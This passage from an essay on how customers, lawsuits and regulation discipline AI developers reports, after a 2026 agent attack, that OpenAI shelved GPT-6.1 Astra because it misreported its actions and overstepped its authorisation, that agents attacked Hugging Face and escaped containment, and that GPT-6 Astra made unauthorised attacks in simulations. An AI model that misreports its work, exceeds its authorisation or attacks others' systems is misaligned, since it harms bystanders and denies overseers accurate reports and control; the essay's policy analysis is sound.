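OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in the months after the attack, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% on the second. These figures come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person. Anthropic reported that its revenue grew by about 47% over the same period, to roughly $17 billion. If many customers had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of the attack, their growth rates would probably have differed more.

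ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal account of what OpenAI told investors. Paying customers made up 8.5% of weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with just over 900 million in early March.

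Some customers may have left without it showing in these totals. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively and released new models that people liked, so it might have grown even faster without the attack. Business customers may also have been waiting for their contracts to end, since many have committed to a minimum spend. The alternatives were not obviously better, as ITPro notes that Anthropic and Meta later admitted their AI systems had behaved in similar ways.

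OpenAI's revenue in the autumn is less clear. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, puts a similar measure at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Both articles rely on unnamed sources. The lower figure fits better with third-quarter revenue, which was equivalent to $40 billion a year.

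If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in October and November and was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. The notices to other organisations and the California lawsuit could have contributed, but the sources mainly blame the disappointing debut of a new model, GPT-6.2. So customers apparently cost OpenAI money within two months, though probably because they expected a better product.

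### The agent that OpenAI decided not to sell

OpenAI's decision to shelve a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence that customers matter. The company had planned to release it in October to handle complicated tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking first.

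Buyers have good reason to refuse an agent like this. A company that tells an agent to pay three invoices doesn't want it to pay a fourth and then hide the payment. Saachi Jain, head of safety systems at OpenAI, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This is how market discipline should work in Klein and Leffler's model, where the threat of lost sales is enough to make a company keep up its quality, and customers never have to leave.

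Fear of regulators and lawsuits could have led to the same decision. News of the shelving came three days after OpenAI reported the September escape, when further trouble would have been especially embarrassing. Nobody outside the company can say how much each motive mattered.

Jain's comment also suggests a limit to what customers can achieve, because models that stay inside the company can meet a lower standard than released ones. The lower standard may be sensible, just as a laboratory can keep a virus that no pharmacy could sell, but it depends on containment, which failed in July.

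Customers also want some of the qualities that make agents dangerous. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to become "lazy" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. ITPro says that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also misbehaved partly because they would not give up on tasks they couldn't solve. A buyer benefits when an agent keeps trying, and may not mind if it oversteps and harms someone else.

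For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on other organisations' software in simulations. OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 in early September, and the Hindustan Times article reports that sales surged. Those sales are an imperfect test of what customers will tolerate, because the institute published its finding several weeks after the launch and had tested a version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. But a buyer who did read the finding would have learned mainly about a danger to other people.

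### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer that stops work for safety reasons may lose customers to one that continues. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

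Two days later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final demand to remove two limits on Claude. It defied a powerful customer in the same week that it gave up a commitment that might have left it behind its rivals.

Anthropic reasonably argued that if one careful company pauses and the others don't, less careful people will build the dangerous models anyway. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. A promise to pause also matters most when keeping it is expensive, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in those cases.

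Customers can create this pressure just by buying the better product, even if they don't want anyone to be careless. Imagine two AI companies that each earn $10 billion a quarter. If only one pauses, a fifth of its customers switch to the other to get a better model, and it loses $2 billion a quarter. If both pause, neither loses anything.

OpenAI's experience in the autumn shows that the pressure is real. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, and its revenue then fell short of its forecast. According to the Journal's sources, this was because the next model did not impress customers. Releasing Astra might not have closed the gap, but a manager deciding whether to delay the next release will probably remember the shortfall.

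Rivalry doesn't prevent every pause, since OpenAI did stop some of its work without waiting for its competitors. But it did so only after serious failures, and the August pause was short. Rai reports that in September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. Companies caught in a race have good reason to want a rule that slows everyone down, as Microsoft did with facial recognition. (A company that is already ahead might also like its rivals to slow down.)

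### Whether developers will keep needing human customers

So far, we have assumed that AI developers need customers, even if those customers don't care about bystanders. Some researchers think developers may eventually need customers much less.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five others, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, companies and governments will need people less, and people will lose the ability to influence them. This could happen simply because each company or government keeps choosing the cheaper or more effective option, even if no AI system rebels.

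Boycotts would weaken, along with other forms of influence. Someone who loses her wages to AI has less money to spend, so companies lose less when she refuses to buy from them. She could turn to the government instead, but Kulveit and his co-authors expect losses of economic and political influence to reinforce each other. A company that has grown rich from AI can spend more on lobbying, and a government that raises most of its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to her.

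In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil. A government funded by oil can neglect its people's health and education because it doesn't rely on taxing their work. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies that earn their money from AI labour would have equally little reason to invest in people. A developer in that position might use its best models to run its own businesses instead of renting the models out, and then there would be no outside customers to object to how it built them.

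These businesses need somebody to buy what they produce, but their buyers don't have to include everyone. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from other companies, many of which sell to ordinary people, and a retailer whose shoppers have no money won't pay for a chatbot to serve them. Still, if a twentieth of the population owned nearly all the wealth, companies could do well by selling to them, to governments and to each other. They would then be accountable only to a small and wealthy group of customers.

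People could also have income without wages, either from shares owned through pension funds or from taxes on AI companies that governments distribute. Norway became rich from oil without neglecting its people, helped by the strong democracy it had built before it found the oil. Drago and Laine see strong institutions as part of the answer, and they want AI's benefits and control over it to be widely shared. The disagreement is largely about whether governments would act before citizens had lost much of their influence.

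Another reply is the economic theory of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at every task, computing power is limited, so it may be profitable to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. But the theory doesn't guarantee that this work would pay enough to live on, and more computing power could push wages down further.

For now, developers badly need customers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Its revenue was $10 billion, so customers covered just under half of its roughly $20.9 billion in costs. Investors had to cover the rest, presumably because they expected more customers later. OpenAI has also committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Both Kulveit's group and Drago and Laine worry that people may be relying on a form of influence that could disappear,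 but neither claims that developers have already stopped needing customers.

### What liability could reach

A court can order an AI company to compensate people it harms, even if they were never customers and so have no business to withdraw. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that this gives companies a reason to protect strangers as well as users. Liability also applies to harm from models the company has not released.

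Rules written for products, like pressure from customers, may not reach models that no one has bought. Constantin noted in an August article that European rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the attack. The European Union's AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

Ordinary negligence law has gaps too. Drivers are not negligent merely because they chose a heavy car, and Weil expects courts to take a similarly narrow view of AI. They would ask whether a developer followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built such a powerful system at all. A developer could therefore follow every established practice and still impose a serious risk on other people without being found negligent.

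Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He helped design a Rhode Island bill that would apply a version of this to AI. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The user couldn't reasonably have known, and the victims may not be able to point to a precaution the developer neglected. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if a human who did the same thing would be liable and nobody else involved had intended it or could have foreseen it.

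Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued against leaving such rules to the states. He warned that different rules in each state would hold back innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that judges lack the technical expertise to apply them consistently. Weil answers that basic liability principles are similar across the country, and that the rewards from useful AI are large enough to make it worth developing even if companies must pay for the harm it does. Weil is probably right about the largest developers, but a single lawsuit might ruin a small company, even if the company eventually won.

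Liability also requires victims to know who harmed them. Some of the organisations that OpenAI contacted may have learned of the intrusions only from its notices. If reporting incidents leads to lawsuits, a company has a reason not to look hard for more. Bonta is already using OpenAI's own count against it. A legal duty to search for incidents and report them would reduce this problem.

The California case shows how hard it is to set a meaningful penalty. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but the company is losing money and an unreleased model has no sales.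 An order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter much more.

### Damage too large for a company to pay

Liability works poorly for the worst disasters because, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, a company cannot lose more than it owns. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Suppose a developer worth that much could spend $2 billion to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost society $10 trillion. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society, a thousandth of $10 trillion. But the developer can lose at most $1.25 trillion, so the precaution is worth only $1.25 billion to it, and it saves money by taking the risk. The threat of lawsuits would do even less to deter the developer if the disaster would kill most of the people who might sue.

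Compulsory insurance could help with damage that is large but not catastrophic, though no insurer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. Weil suggests that a federal law could combine such insurance with liability. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, as they do with airlines. The required coverage would have to be high, unlike the minimum that most American states set for drivers.

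In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed making developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. If an AI system causes modest damage in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe the developer risked. In the example above, a developer that faced a $10 billion penalty after a near miss would have good reason to spend the $2 billion. The court would have to estimate the probability and cost of a catastrophe that never happened, and experts would disagree widely about both. But the developer would still be in business and able to pay.
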